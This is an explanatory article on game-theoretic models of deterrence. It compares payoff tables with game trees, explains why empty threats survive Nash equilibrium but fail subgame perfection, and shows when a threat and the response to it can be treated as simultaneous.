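# Normal-form and extensive-form models of deterrence: when the order of moves matters

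## What is a deterrent threat, and how do a payoff table and a game tree describe it?

Deterrence is the attempt to keep someone from doing something by making them expect to be worse off if they do it. A country that fears invasion can fortify its border until an invasion would probably fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Or it can leave the border thinly held and threaten to bomb the invader's cities, which is deterrence by punishment. Outside war, criminal penalties work partly by threat of punishment, and so does a dominant firm's warning that it will start a price war against any newcomer.

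Threats of punishment are awkward to analyse. They are conditional, so a defender never has to carry out a threat that works. Punishing usually hurts the defender too, so if the threat fails, the defender may not want to carry it out.

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The parties making the choices are called players, and each player has a number, called a payoff, for every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. In a model of deterrence, the players are the defender, who threatens to retaliate, and the attacker, whom the defender wants to deter. The attacker is called that even if it never attacks. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Representation of Games*, a chapter of lecture notes, anyone who models such a situation has to state who the players are, what each can do, how much each values every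 outcome and what each knows.

There are two standard ways to write this down. The extensive form, or game tree, shows the order of moves and what each player knows when moving. The normal form, or payoff table, lists each player's complete strategies and the payoffs from every combination. Many authors call the normal form the strategic form.

Deterrence theory first developed using payoff tables. According to Zagare and Slantchev's *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, a survey of formal work on international relations, Cold War theorists relied heavily on Chicken, the two-by-two game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. From the early to mid-1980s the field moved to game trees, partly because crises consist of moves and countermoves, and a payoff table doesn't show the order of moves.

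### A small threat game as a tree

A small game can illustrate both forms. The attacker either attacks or refrains. If it refrains, both sides get 0. If it attacks, the defender either concedes, in which case the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 1, or retaliates, in which case each side loses 1000. With the defender's payoff first, the three outcomes are (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1000, −1000).

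The game tree starts at the root, where the attacker chooses between two branches. "Refrain" leads to an end point with payoffs (0, 0). "Attack" leads to a second decision point, where the defender chooses between "concede", which ends the game with payoffs (−1, 1), and "retaliate", which ends it with (−1000, −1000). The tree has no branch for announcing the threat because it covers only what the two sides can do after any announcement.

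A game tree must also show what a player knows when its turn comes, which it does with information sets. An information set is a group of points in the tree that the player moving there cannot tell apart. In the threat game each set holds just one point, since the defender moves only after an attack and knows that the attack has happened. If the defender instead had to decide whether to launch before it could learn what the attacker had done, the tree would also need a decision point for the defender after "refrain", and the two points would form one information set. The defender would have to do the same thing at both, because it could not tell which one it had reached. The available moves must also be identical throughout an information set, because a player who saw different options could work out where it was.

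This form of the tree comes from Harold Kuhn's 1950 model of extensive games, which quickly replaced the earlier one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

### From the tree to the table

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what a player would do at every point where it might have to move, or more exactly at every information set. To convert a game tree into a payoff table, one lists each player's strategies and then follows every pair of strategies through the tree to the payoffs at the end.

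The attacker has one decision point with two options, so it has two strategies, "attack" and "refrain". The defender also has one decision point with two options, and its strategies are "retaliate if attacked" and "concede if attacked". Both of the defender's strategies are conditional, so a defender that plans to retaliate but is not attacked follows its plan by doing nothing.

Each side has two strategies, so there are four pairs. If the attacker attacks, the payoffs are (−1000, −1000) when the defender retaliates and (−1, 1) when the defender concedes. If the attacker refrains, the game ends before the defender can move, so both of the defender's plans lead to the same end point and (0, 0) appears twice in the table.

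| Defender's plan | Attacker attacks | Attacker refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate if the attack comes | −1000, −1000 | 0, 0 |
| Concede if the attack comes | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The same method works for any finite tree, but the tables soon become large because the number of strategies a player has is the product of the number of options at each of their decision points. In an example from Bonanno's (2015) game theory textbook, a player with three decision points, offering three, two and four options, has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 strategies. If the game involves chance, the table shows expected payoffs. For example, if the defender's missiles failed to launch one time in ten, and a failed launch had the same payoffs as conceding, the cell for attack against retaliation would become (−900.1, −899.9).

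A player's plan covers even situations that the plan itself, or the other side's plan, will prevent from arising. Bonanno defends this practice in several ways. A cautious player might want instructions in case someone makes a mistake, or the plan might be a set of orders for an agent who plays on the player's behalf. He also suggests reading a strategy as the other player's belief about what this player would do. This last reading suits deterrence best, because when a threat works, the defender never has to respond to an attack. The response exists only as something the attacker expects, and the attacker decides whether to attack based on that expectation.

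In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded the field, von Neumann and Morgenstern formalised the concept of a strategy as a complete plan, which led directly to what they called the "final simplification" of the description of a game. If every player has a plan for every contingency, nothing remains to decide once play begins, and a referee could collect the plans in sealed envelopes and work out the result. So one can treat a game of any length, chess included, as a game in which each player chooses one plan without seeing what the others have chosen. *The normal form is not sufficient* describes the traditional defence of this step, which is that one can assume, without loss of generality, that players form their plans simultaneously and independently at the start. Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook attributes this defence to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Whether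 the step loses anything is still in dispute.

### What each form predicts

Predicting an outcome from either form requires a rule for what sensible players would do. The most common rule is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a small table, one can check each cell for this property.

- **Retaliate, attack (−1000, −1000).** Either side would do better by switching, so this is no equilibrium.
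- **Concede, refrain (0, 0).** The attacker could switch to attacking and get 1 instead of 0, so this is no equilibrium either.
- **Concede, attack (−1, 1).** The defender would drop from −1 to −1000 by retaliating, and the attacker would drop from 1 to 0 by refraining. Nobody gains by switching, and this is an equilibrium.
- **Retaliate, refrain (0, 0).** The attacker would drop from 0 to −1000 by attacking. The defender would still get 0 if it changed its plan, because no attack is coming. This is an equilibrium too.

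So the table has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning that no player randomises. Deterrence fails in one and succeeds completely in the other.

Players can also use a mixed strategy, which is a plan to choose among strategies at random with stated probabilities. If the defender retaliates with probability *p*, an attack gives the attacker −1000*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 1001*p*. This is below zero when *p* exceeds 1/1001, so about a one-in-a-thousand chance of retaliation is enough to make refraining the better choice. Every *p* from 1/1001 upwards gives another Nash equilibrium in which the attacker refrains, because a defender who faces no attack loses nothing by planning to retaliate with that probability.

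A player with a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before play starts. The player could instead randomise at each decision as it comes up, which may seem more natural. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) explains Kuhn's 1953 theorem that the difference does not matter if players never forget what they once knew or did. The defender in the threat game has only one decision, so the two methods are the same for it.

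The tree allows a stricter test, called subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the tree that could be played as a separate game. It begins at a single point where the player to move knows which point has been reached, includes everything that follows, and does not split any information set. The threat game has two subgames, the whole game and the part after an attack, where only the defender has a choice. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the concept to deal with threats of this kind.

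In the subgame after an attack, the defender chooses between −1 for conceding and −1000 for retaliating, so the only equilibrium there is to concede. The pair "retaliate, refrain" therefore fails the test, as do all the mixed equilibria in which the defender retaliates with positive probability. This leaves only "concede, attack", the one of the table's two pure equilibria in which the attacker gets its way. The defender's threat is an empty threat, one that its maker would not want to carry out if the time came. It can survive in a Nash equilibrium because the defender never has to carry it out as long as the attacker refrains.

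Backward induction reaches the same answer more quickly. It solves a tree from its last moves to its first, assuming a best choice at each point. In the threat game, the defender moves last and concedes, so one can replace that decision with its result, (−1, 1). The attacker then compares 1 from attacking with 0 from refraining, and attacks. For finite games in which every player sees all earlier moves, Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, show that this procedure finds all the subgame-perfect equilibria and nothing else. They also show that there is exactly one such equilibrium if no player, at any point where it moves, is indifferent between two outcomes still reachable. The threat game meets that condition.

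A threat can still deter if the defender would prefer to carry it out. If the defender's payoff from conceding were −2000 instead of −1, the defender would prefer to retaliate after an attack, for a payoff of −1000, and an attacker who reasons backwards would refrain. "Retaliate, refrain" would then be the subgame-perfect equilibrium of the tree and the only pure equilibrium in the table. The two forms give the same prediction in this case, but they differ when the defender would rather not carry out the threat.

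The same pattern appears in Bonanno's business example, in which a monopolist earning $5 million faces a firm that could enter its market or make $1 million elsewhere. A price war would leave both with nothing, while sharing the market would give each $2 million. The payoff table has an equilibrium in which the firm stays out for fear of a price war. Backward induction eliminates this equilibrium because, once the firm has entered, the monopolist would rather share the market than fight.

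### Two meanings of "normal form"

The term "normal form" refers to two kinds of table that are easy to confuse in discussions of deterrence. In the kind built so far, the rows and columns are complete plans derived from a game tree. In the other, they are single actions, which each side takes without seeing what the other does. Game theory has no standard names for the two kinds, so we can call them "plan tables" and "action tables."

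*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) uses "normal form" for a table of actions, which models players who choose simultaneously, without knowing each other's choices. In its example, a deterring game, the defender is either willing to carry out its threat or bluffing, and the attacker either attacks or does not. Three of the four cells have the same payoffs as the threat game: (−1000, −1000) for an attack on a willing defender, (−1, 1) for an attack on a bluffer, and (0, 0) for no attack on a bluffer. The payoffs differ only when the defender is willing and the attacker does not attack, where they are (1, −1).

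A plan table for the threat game could not contain that last cell. In the tree, the game ends when the attacker refrains, so the defender's plan cannot affect the payoffs and the two cells under "refrain" must match. In the table of Vonk and colleagues, the defender gets 1 for being willing and 0 for being unwilling when no attack comes. Their table also has two pure equilibria, which look like those of the threat game. But in the equilibrium with successful deterrence, their defender strictly prefers to be willing, whereas the defender in the threat game is indifferent.

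Both of these tables are two by two, which is partly why people confuse them. The difference is clear when the defender has a choice to make no matter what the attacker does. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) works through a crisis game of this sort, in which each side can escalate or hold back. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, both get 0. This is Chicken again, with outcomes ranked as in the deterring game of Vonk and colleagues.

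Suppose first that neither side sees the other's move. The two-by-two action table favours neither side. It has one equilibrium in which only the attacker escalates, one in which only the defender does, and a mixed equilibrium. With these payoffs, each side escalates with probability 1/5 in the mixed equilibrium, so disaster strikes one time in 25.

If the attacker moves first and the defender sees the move before responding, the defender has two decision points, one after each possible move, and therefore four plans.

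| Defender's plan | Attacker escalates | Attacker holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate either way | −5, −5 | 1, −1 |
| Escalate only if the attacker does | −5, −5 | 0, 0 |
| Escalate only if the attacker holds back | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Never escalate | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This plan table has three pure equilibria. In two of them the attacker escalates, and the defender plans either never to escalate or to escalate only if the attacker holds back. In the third, the attacker holds back because the defender plans to escalate either way. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which the defender would back down if the attacker escalated and would escalate if the attacker held back, so the attacker escalates and wins. The players, actions and payoffs are the same as in the simultaneous version, but the sequential game has a definite winner, the side that moves first.

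Apt and Simon give a simpler example, Matching Pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match, while the second wins if they differ. If they choose simultaneously, the game has no pure equilibrium. If the second player can see the first player's choice before choosing, the table derived from the tree has four columns instead of two, and the game has two pure equilibria, both of which the second player wins.

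In the crisis game, the action table consists of the first and last rows of the plan table, "escalate either way" and "never escalate". These plans ignore what the attacker does, and they are the only plans available to a defender who cannot see the attacker's move. In the game tree, that defender's two decision points form a single information set, and the plan table derived from this tree is the action table. The two meanings of "normal form" therefore coincide when neither side can observe the other before acting, and they can be safely interchanged only in that case.

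The phrase "simultaneous choice" adds to the confusion because it fits both tables. Hillas and Kohlberg write that the strategic form lets one think of the players as making single, simultaneous choices. In a plan table, the players choose plans, which may include waiting to see what the other side does, whereas in an action table they choose acts without waiting.

The rows missing from the action table matter a good deal for deterrence. A deterrent threat is a plan to escalate if the attacker does and hold back otherwise. The action table has no row for this plan, but the plan table does, which lets us see what is wrong with the threat. In this game it does the defender little good because, as Slantchev points out, it is not a best response to anything the attacker might do. The defender would rather back down after an escalation and escalate after restraint.

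## When can a threat and the response to it be treated as simultaneous?

A table of single actions is the right model if neither side knows the other's choice when it makes its own, even if the choices happen at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One firm may commit months before the other, but if neither knows what the other has decided or will decide, they are playing a simultaneous game. Chess is sequential because each player sees the last move before replying. It would become simultaneous if the players called their moves from separate rooms without hearing each other.

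On the standard view, a threat and the response to it can be treated as simultaneous if each side chooses without seeing the other's move. *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021), a review of military uses of the theory, counts a game as simultaneous whenever no player can observe an earlier move, even if the moves come at different times. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes a simultaneous game as one in which a player acts first and hides the action. Zagare writes in *Game Theory*, a textbook chapter on security studies, that choosing simultaneously "amounts to the same thing" as choosing without information about the other side's strategy.

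An example from physics shows that simultaneity in a game depends on information rather than clock time. *Games in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2020) puts one player on Earth and the other on Mars, at least four minutes away at the speed of light. If each decides before light from the other's decision could arrive, then according to special relativity, observers can disagree about which decision came first. The moves then have no fixed order, so a payoff table describes the game fully. If the players sit in one room and decide in turn, the second can know what the first did, and the game needs a tree. Fourny's players know everything that a signal could have told them. Governments often don't, so in deterrence, secrecy rather than distance usually keeps each side from knowing the other's move.

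Both models also assume that the two sides agree on who can see what. *Beyond Normal Form Invariance* (Hammond, 2007) lists among the basic assumptions of game theory that all the players know the structure of the game. If a defender secretly reads the attacker's orders, the defender is responding to a move it has seen, while the attacker believes that neither side can see the other's choice. Neither the action table nor a simple tree in which the defender sees the move fits this case, because the attacker doesn't know which game it is in.

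### The deterring game and its conditions

Vonk and colleagues' deterring game is a useful test because they defend treating a threat and an attack as simultaneous even though the threat comes first. Its payoffs are given below, with the defender's first.

| Defender | Attacker attacks | Attacker does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Follow through | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Bluff | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

They agree that the defender acts first, by threatening retaliation. But the defender's only decision in their model is whether to follow through on the threat. Since this decision "does not occur after the attacker's move", they treat it and the attacker's choice as effectively simultaneous.

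At first sight this looks wrong, because retaliation obviously comes after an attack. The argument works only if "follow through" stands for something that the defender settled earlier and can no longer change. Spelled out, it needs three conditions:

- Issuing the threat is not a choice in the model. Resolved and bluffing defenders both issue it, so the attacker learns nothing from hearing it.
- The defender settles whether it will retaliate before it sees any attack, and cannot reconsider afterwards.
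- The attacker cannot find out what the defender has settled.

Vonk and colleagues state the condition about the threat explicitly. The rule that the defender cannot reconsider is implicit in the payoffs, since a defender who chose "follow through" and is then attacked gets −1000 and cannot back out. The attacker's ignorance of the defender's choice follows from Vonk and colleagues' definition of a normal-form game.

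These conditions are hard to meet in a real crisis. If the defender makes its threat by mobilising troops, which a bluffer might not pay for, the attacker may learn something from the threat, so it needs its own branch in a game tree. A president may wait until the missiles have landed to decide how to respond, rather than settling the response in advance. An attacker with a good spy in the defender's cabinet can learn the defender's choice, which the table treats as hidden.

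### Four ways to play the same game

When neither side sees the other's choice, the game has a mixed equilibrium as well as two pure ones, successful deterrence and successful attack. Let *p* be the probability that the defender follows through. Attacking gives the attacker −1000*p* + (1 − *p*), and not attacking gives it −*p*, so the attacker is indifferent when *p* = 1/1000. The payoffs are symmetric, so the defender is indifferent when the attacker attacks with probability 1/1000. In this equilibrium, the attacker attacks and the defender follows through one time in a million, and each side's expected payoff is −0.001.

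If the defender chooses first but the attacker can't see the choice, the attacker's two decision points form a single information set, so the table and its three equilibria are the same as before. The tree describes this game correctly, but solving it gives the same answers as the table. Sequence alone therefore doesn't require the extensive form. Vonk and colleagues include this game among their examples, although they say that acts which happen in sequence need the "more refined" extensive form.

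There is some evidence that people treat an unseen first move as an advantage anyway. Hammond discusses Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing it. Experiments suggest that the player who moves first gets its preferred outcome more often, even though the other player can't see the move. Hammond's explanation is that both players can work out what the first mover would say if it could talk. This probably doesn't apply well to deterrence, because the first mover in Battle of the Sexes wants the other player to know the truth, while a bluffing defender wants the attacker to believe a lie. The defender gets 0 if the attacker stays away and −1 if the attacker calls the bluff.

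The analysis changes when the attacker can see the defender's choice. If it sees that the defender will follow through, it gets −1000 from attacking and −1 from not attacking, so it doesn't attack. If it sees a bluff, it gets 1 from attacking and 0 from not attacking, so it attacks. The defender therefore gets 1 from following through and −1 from bluffing, so it chooses to follow through and the attacker doesn't attack.

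This version has another Nash equilibrium, in which the attacker plans to attack no matter what it sees and the defender bluffs. The attacker would not want to attack a defender who will certainly retaliate, so its threat to do so is empty and subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium.

Finally, suppose the attacker moves first and the defender sees the move before choosing. After an attack, the defender prefers −1 to −1000 and doesn't retaliate. If there is no attack, it prefers 1 to 0 and chooses "follow through". The attacker gets 1 by attacking and −1 by holding back, so it attacks and succeeds. The first mover won in Slantchev's crisis game for the same reason.

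| Who chooses first | Does the other side see the choice? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Successful deterrence, successful attack, or mixed with 1/1000 each |
| Defender | No | The same three equilibria |
| Defender | Yes | No attack (1, −1) |
| Attacker | Yes | Attack without retaliation (−1, 1) |

Each of the two versions with a visible first move leads to one of the simultaneous game's pure equilibria. An analyst who wrongly used the action table would therefore find both the true outcome and its opposite among the equilibria, so the table would be little help in predicting whether an attack will come.

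### What the payoff for toughness does

The deterring game gives the defender a payoff of 1 for being ready to follow through when no attack comes, which a pure threat of retaliation does not. If that payoff is *t* instead of 1 and the probability of an attack is *q*, the defender's expected payoff is −1000*q* + *t*(1 − *q*) from being ready to follow through and −*q* from bluffing. The two are equal when *q* = *t*/(999 + *t*), which is 1/1000 when *t* is 1 and falls to zero as *t* does.

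With a pure threat, where *t* is zero, any chance of an attack makes the defender strictly prefer to concede. This eliminates the equilibrium in which both sides gamble, along with its one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Using this game to estimate the risk of accidental war therefore means, in effect, estimating how much the defender values being tough in peacetime.

It's also hard to say why the attacker in the deterring game loses 1 by not attacking a resolved defender. Vonk and colleagues label their table a Game of Chicken, and in Chicken such a loss makes sense because everyone sees who swerved. But in the simultaneous version of the deterring game, the attacker can't observe the defender's resolve before choosing. Perhaps it finds out later and loses prestige. If it never finds out, it has no obvious reason to be worse off than if it had held back from attacking a bluffer.

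### When visible moves make no difference

In some games, the order of moves makes no difference even if the second player sees the first player's move. The simplest case is when the second player has a strictly dominant action, meaning one that is better for it than any other, whatever the first player does. The second player takes that action regardless of what it sees, so the first player can do no better than choose its best reply to that action, as in the simultaneous game.

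Zagare's arms race game can be treated as simultaneous because the order of moves doesn't change the outcome. Two states each decide whether to arm, and each ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A state gets 4 if it alone arms, 3 if neither arms, 2 if both arm, and 1 if only the other arms. Arming is better whatever the other state does, so both arm when neither can see the other's choice. If the second state can see the first's choice, it still arms, getting 4 instead of 3 if the first has not armed and 2 instead of 1 if it has. The first state expects this and arms too. This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through its game tree with the same result.

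A defender who would lose more by conceding than by fighting is also in this position. Following through would then be strictly dominant in the deterring game, so the attacker would not attack whether the two sides chose without seeing each other's choice, the attacker moved first and the defender saw it, or the defender moved first and the attacker saw it.

That last agreement depends on the particular payoffs, because the side with the dominant action moves first in that case. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example where the agreement fails. The first player gets more from "up" than from "down" whatever the second player does, and when neither can see the other's move, each gets 1. If the second player can see the first player's move, the first player does better to commit to "down", because this changes the second player's best reply and gives the first player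 2.

The dominance must also be strict. With a pure threat of retaliation, the defender's two options give the same payoff when no attack comes. This tie lets an empty threat deter when the choices are simultaneous, but not when the defender sees the attack first.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) describes a more general check, which it credits to Rosenthal. An equilibrium of the simultaneous game passes if it is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium whichever player moves first, when the second player sees the strategy the first has committed to. The arms race passes, but neither pure equilibrium of the original deterring game does, since each survives only when the side it favours moves first. A modeller who isn't sure about the order of moves can rely with more confidence on an equilibrium that passes.

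The other harmless case is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, provided that the second player sees only the first player's mixed strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

max over σ₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(σ₁, s₂) = min over σ₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, σ₂).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the players' mixed strategies, s₁ and s₂ are their pure strategies, and u₁ is player 1's payoff. On the left, player 1 reveals its probabilities and player 2 picks the reply that gives player 1 the lowest payoff. On the right, player 2 reveals its probabilities and player 1 picks its best reply. The two sides are equal, so neither player does worse by going first. Conitzer points out that the best mixed strategies to commit to in such a game are therefore the same as the Nash equilibrium strategies.

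Whether the moves can be treated as simultaneous depends on what the second player sees. In Matching Pennies with a stake of 1, someone who shows heads with probability *h* loses |2*h* − 1| on average to an opponent who knows *h*, and so loses nothing by setting *h* to 1/2. An opponent who sees the coin itself wins every time. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, similarly distinguish followers who observe the leader's actual action from followers who know only how often the leader takes each action over the long run. Randomising doesn't help against followers who observe the action, because they see the result of the draw before they respond. In some guarding problems, the attacker knows the patrol's habits but not where it is tonight, so the moves can still be treated as simultaneous.

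A deterrent threat and the response to it mostly can't be treated as simultaneous, because both sides want to avoid a war. In the deterring game, the payoffs add up to zero in every cell except the one where an attack meets retaliation, where they add up to −2000. According to Zagare, almost all game-theoretic work in security studies in the early 1950s treated conflicts between states as zero-sum, and games with mixed motives became standard only towards the end of the decade. In the zero-sum models, analysts could safely ignore the order of moves as long as a player's enemy could learn only that player's mixed strategy. They could no longer count on this once they allowed for a shared interest in avoiding disaster.

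It may also be unsafe to treat moves as simultaneous in a game that only resembles a zero-sum game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both get that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis note that the game is "almost strictly competitive", a class that shares several properties with zero-sum games, and that its only Nash equilibrium gives each player 2. But if one player can first commit to naming 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability, and the other knows this, 99 is a best reply, and both expect 98⅓ if the other player chooses it.

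### An automatic retaliation system

A defender can install a machine that launches a counter-attack when its sensors detect an attack. The defender makes this decision well in advance, perhaps years before any attack. If nobody can switch the machine off, it meets the condition that the defender cannot reconsider, and does so better than any leader's resolve could. Whether the simultaneous table fits then depends on what the attacker can see.

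If the attacker can inspect the machine and confirm that it works, the defender has moved first and visibly, and no attack comes. If the defender keeps the machine secret, the choices are simultaneous. An announcement the attacker can't verify changes little, since a defender without a machine could make the same one.

Keeping the machine secret looks even worse if installing it lowers the defender's payoff by some amount *c*, which might include the risk of a false alarm. With the payoffs of a pure threat, where toughness brings no reward, the defender gets −*c* with the machine and 0 without it if there is no attack, and −1000 − *c* with the machine and −1 without it if there is one. Not installing the machine is strictly dominant, so an attacker who can't see whether it is installed will assume it isn't and attack. If the attacker can see, installing the machine gives the defender −*c*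 instead of −1, which is worthwhile whenever *c* is below 1.

If someone in the defender's government can use an override switch to stop the launch after an attack begins, and the attacker knows it, the real decision comes after the attack. The defender then uses the switch, because its payoff is −1 if it stops the launch and −1000 if it doesn't.

### Two sides deciding whether to strike first

Suppose two hostile states each decide whether to strike or wait. If each must give its order before it can learn of the other's, their choices belong in an action table, even if one order goes out an hour earlier. The delay before warning arrives has the same effect as the four-minute signal delay between Earth and Mars.

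Whether better warning would help depends on the payoffs. In Slantchev's crisis game, a side that sees the other escalate prefers to back down, so being able to see is a disadvantage when the other side knows about it. But better warning can help if each state would rather wait when the other waits and strike when the other strikes. Suppose, for example, that both states get 0 if they wait and −5 if both strike, and that if only one strikes, the striker gets −1 and its victim −10. If neither can see the other's move before choosing, there are two pure equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both strike because each expects the other to. If one state moves first and the other sees its move, the first state knows that it will get 0 by waiting and −5 by striking, so it waits, and the other does too.

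If a first blow may destroy some of the victim's weapons, "both strike" is not a single outcome, because the payoffs depend on who struck earlier. The timing of the strikes then matters even if neither side sees the other's move, and the action table needs separate actions for striking at different times.

The other is that a state can wait today and choose again tomorrow, after learning whether the other side struck. The table therefore describes only a period too short for warning to arrive, and a whole crisis is a series of such periods joined in a tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about firms that plan their marketing in secret and then compete openly on price. If the best marketing plan depends on the price competition that will follow, analysts have to treat both stages as a single game. Similarly, a state can't judge whether to strike tonight without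 working out what each side would do tomorrow.

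## Why can a payoff table accept a threat that nobody would carry out?

In the threat game, the defender loses 1000 by retaliating and 1 by conceding, yet its plan to retaliate is part of a Nash equilibrium. The defender loses nothing from the plan as long as no attack comes, however large the loss from retaliating would be.

Reinhard Selten pointed this out in 1965 in a paper on competition between a few large firms. David Henderson's encyclopedia entry on Selten gives its English title as *An oligopoly model with demand inertia*. Hillas and Kohlberg describe the insight as being about pairs of mistaken beliefs, each of which can make the other player look rational. The attacker refrains because it expects retaliation, so the defender loses nothing by planning to retaliate. The defender keeps that plan because it expects no attack, and the plan makes refraining sensible. Each side is responding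 well to the other, but the attacker is wrong about what the defender would do if attacked.

The Nash condition allows such a threat because it tests plans before play begins. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) explains that a plan that is best at that stage is also best at every point play will reach, but may be bad anywhere else. Subgame perfection extends the test to unreached parts of the tree that form games of their own. In his Nobel lecture, Selten called it the simplest refinement of ordinary equilibrium.

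The table accepts any such threat if the probability of retaliation, *p*, is at least 1/1001. More generally, if the attacker gains *g* from a successful attack and loses *L* when the defender retaliates, the threshold is *g*/(*g* + *L*). If *g* is 1 and *L* is one million, the threshold is about one in a million.

This arithmetic resembles a well-known argument for nuclear deterrence. *Deterrence theory*, a review by Quackenbush (2010), describes the view of structural deterrence theorists, who explain peace by the balance of power and the cost of war. They hold that the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation will stop an attack, whereas a state facing only conventional weapons may sensibly attack if it thinks it will probably win. This argument is right about the attacker but takes *p* as given. A defender who is free to choose after an attack would set *p* to zero, not to 1/1001. If the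 defender would always prefer to concede, a small probability of retaliation is no more believable than a large one.

### Deleting weakly dominated plans

An analyst can remove the empty threat without drawing a tree by deleting weakly dominated plans. One plan weakly dominates another if it never gives a player less and sometimes gives more. In the threat game, conceding gives the defender −1 instead of −1000 if an attack comes, and both plans give 0 if none does. Conceding therefore weakly dominates retaliating and every mixed plan with some chance of retaliation. Once the analyst deletes those plans, only conceding remains, so the attacker attacks.

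Zagare's textbook chapter applies the same test to a game from John Harsanyi. State A can cooperate, which gives A 1 and B 3, or defect. If A defects, B can punish A, which leaves both with 0, or go along, which gives each 2. B would like A to cooperate for fear of punishment, but going along weakly dominates punishing. Harsanyi objected that equilibria of this kind involve "irrational behavior and irrational expectations by the players about each other's behavior."

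Deleting weakly dominated plans assumes more than rationality, because a defender who is certain that no attack will come has no reason to prefer one plan to the other. The usual justification is that nobody should be that certain. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, makes this point about a monopolist who threatens a newcomer with a price war. If there is even a small chance that the newcomer enters by mistake, planning to fight is worse than planning to share.

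The method breaks down in longer trees. In an example from Hillas and Kohlberg, recast here as a threat, the attacker can refrain or attack. After an attack the defender can retaliate, which ends the game, or give way. If the defender gives way, the attacker moves again and can either settle for its gains or press on, which harms both sides. The table, with the defender's payoff first, is:

| Defender's plan | Attacker refrains | Attacker attacks, then settles | Attacker attacks, then presses on |
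|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 5, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Give way | 5, 2 | 1, 4 | −1, −1 |

An attacker who got the chance would settle, since 4 is better than −1. The defender would therefore give way, and the attacker would attack. But the table also has an equilibrium in which the attacker refrains for fear of retaliation. Retaliation is not weakly dominated here, because it does better than giving way against an attacker who would press on, even though no sensible attacker would do so.

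Deleting the last column and then looking for dominated plans again does remove the threat. But Hillas and Kohlberg also have a game in which no plan dominates any other, so there is nothing to delete. The first player can take a safe 5 or enter a contest in which both sides choose without seeing each other's move. Every equilibrium of the contest gives the first player at least 6, so it ought to enter. The table still has equilibria in which the first player stays out, because it expects the second player to mix two actions in a way that would leave the first player with 4 at most. The second player would not want to mix like that if the contest took place.

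Repeated deletion is also harder to justify than a single round. Hillas and Kohlberg note that the first round breaks a tie by assuming that an unlikely attack is still possible, while later rounds assume that the plans already deleted are impossible.

### When the defender cannot tell which attack it faces

Subgame perfection handles both of those trees, but it doesn't test every decision. If the defender can see that something hostile has happened but not what, it doesn't know which point of the tree it has reached, so its decision doesn't start a subgame and isn't tested.

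Hillas and Kohlberg show this with a game that needs only a small change to the threat game. The attacker can refrain or choose between two hostile moves, which we can call a large and a small incursion. The defender learns that there has been an incursion but not which kind, and then concedes or retaliates. With the defender's payoff first:

| Defender's plan | Attacker refrains | Large incursion | Small incursion |
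|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 5, 2 | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Retaliate | 5, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Retaliation is an empty threat, because the defender gets 1 from conceding and 0 from retaliating whichever incursion it faces. But "retaliate, refrain" is a Nash equilibrium, and it is also subgame perfect because the only subgame is the whole game. The cruder test of eliminating weakly dominated strategies does rule it out, since conceding weakly dominates retaliating.

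A modeller could redraw this tree so that the attacker first decides whether to attack and then decides how. That creates a subgame after the first decision, and subgame perfection then rules out the threat. But the verdict about credibility then depends on whether the modeller splits one decision in two, which is uncomfortable. Redrawing the tree also doesn't always work. Hillas and Kohlberg suggest letting chance decide which of the two incursions is worth 5, and telling only the attacker. It is then hard to find any way to draw the game so that subgame perfection rules out the threat.

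In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) wrote that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature, and renamed the old concept "subgame perfect". His new concept assumes that players make mistakes with very small probabilities, so play can reach every part of the game tree.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, took a more direct approach. A sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a set of beliefs. The beliefs are the probabilities that the player at each information set assigns to the points in it, and they cover even the information sets that play should never reach. Each decision must be best for the rest of the game, given those beliefs and the other players' strategies.

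In the incursion game, suppose the defender believes that it faces the large incursion with probability *m*. Conceding gives the defender 1 and retaliating gives it 0 for every value of *m*, so the threat fails. The attacker expects the defender to concede and chooses the large incursion, which gives the attacker 5.

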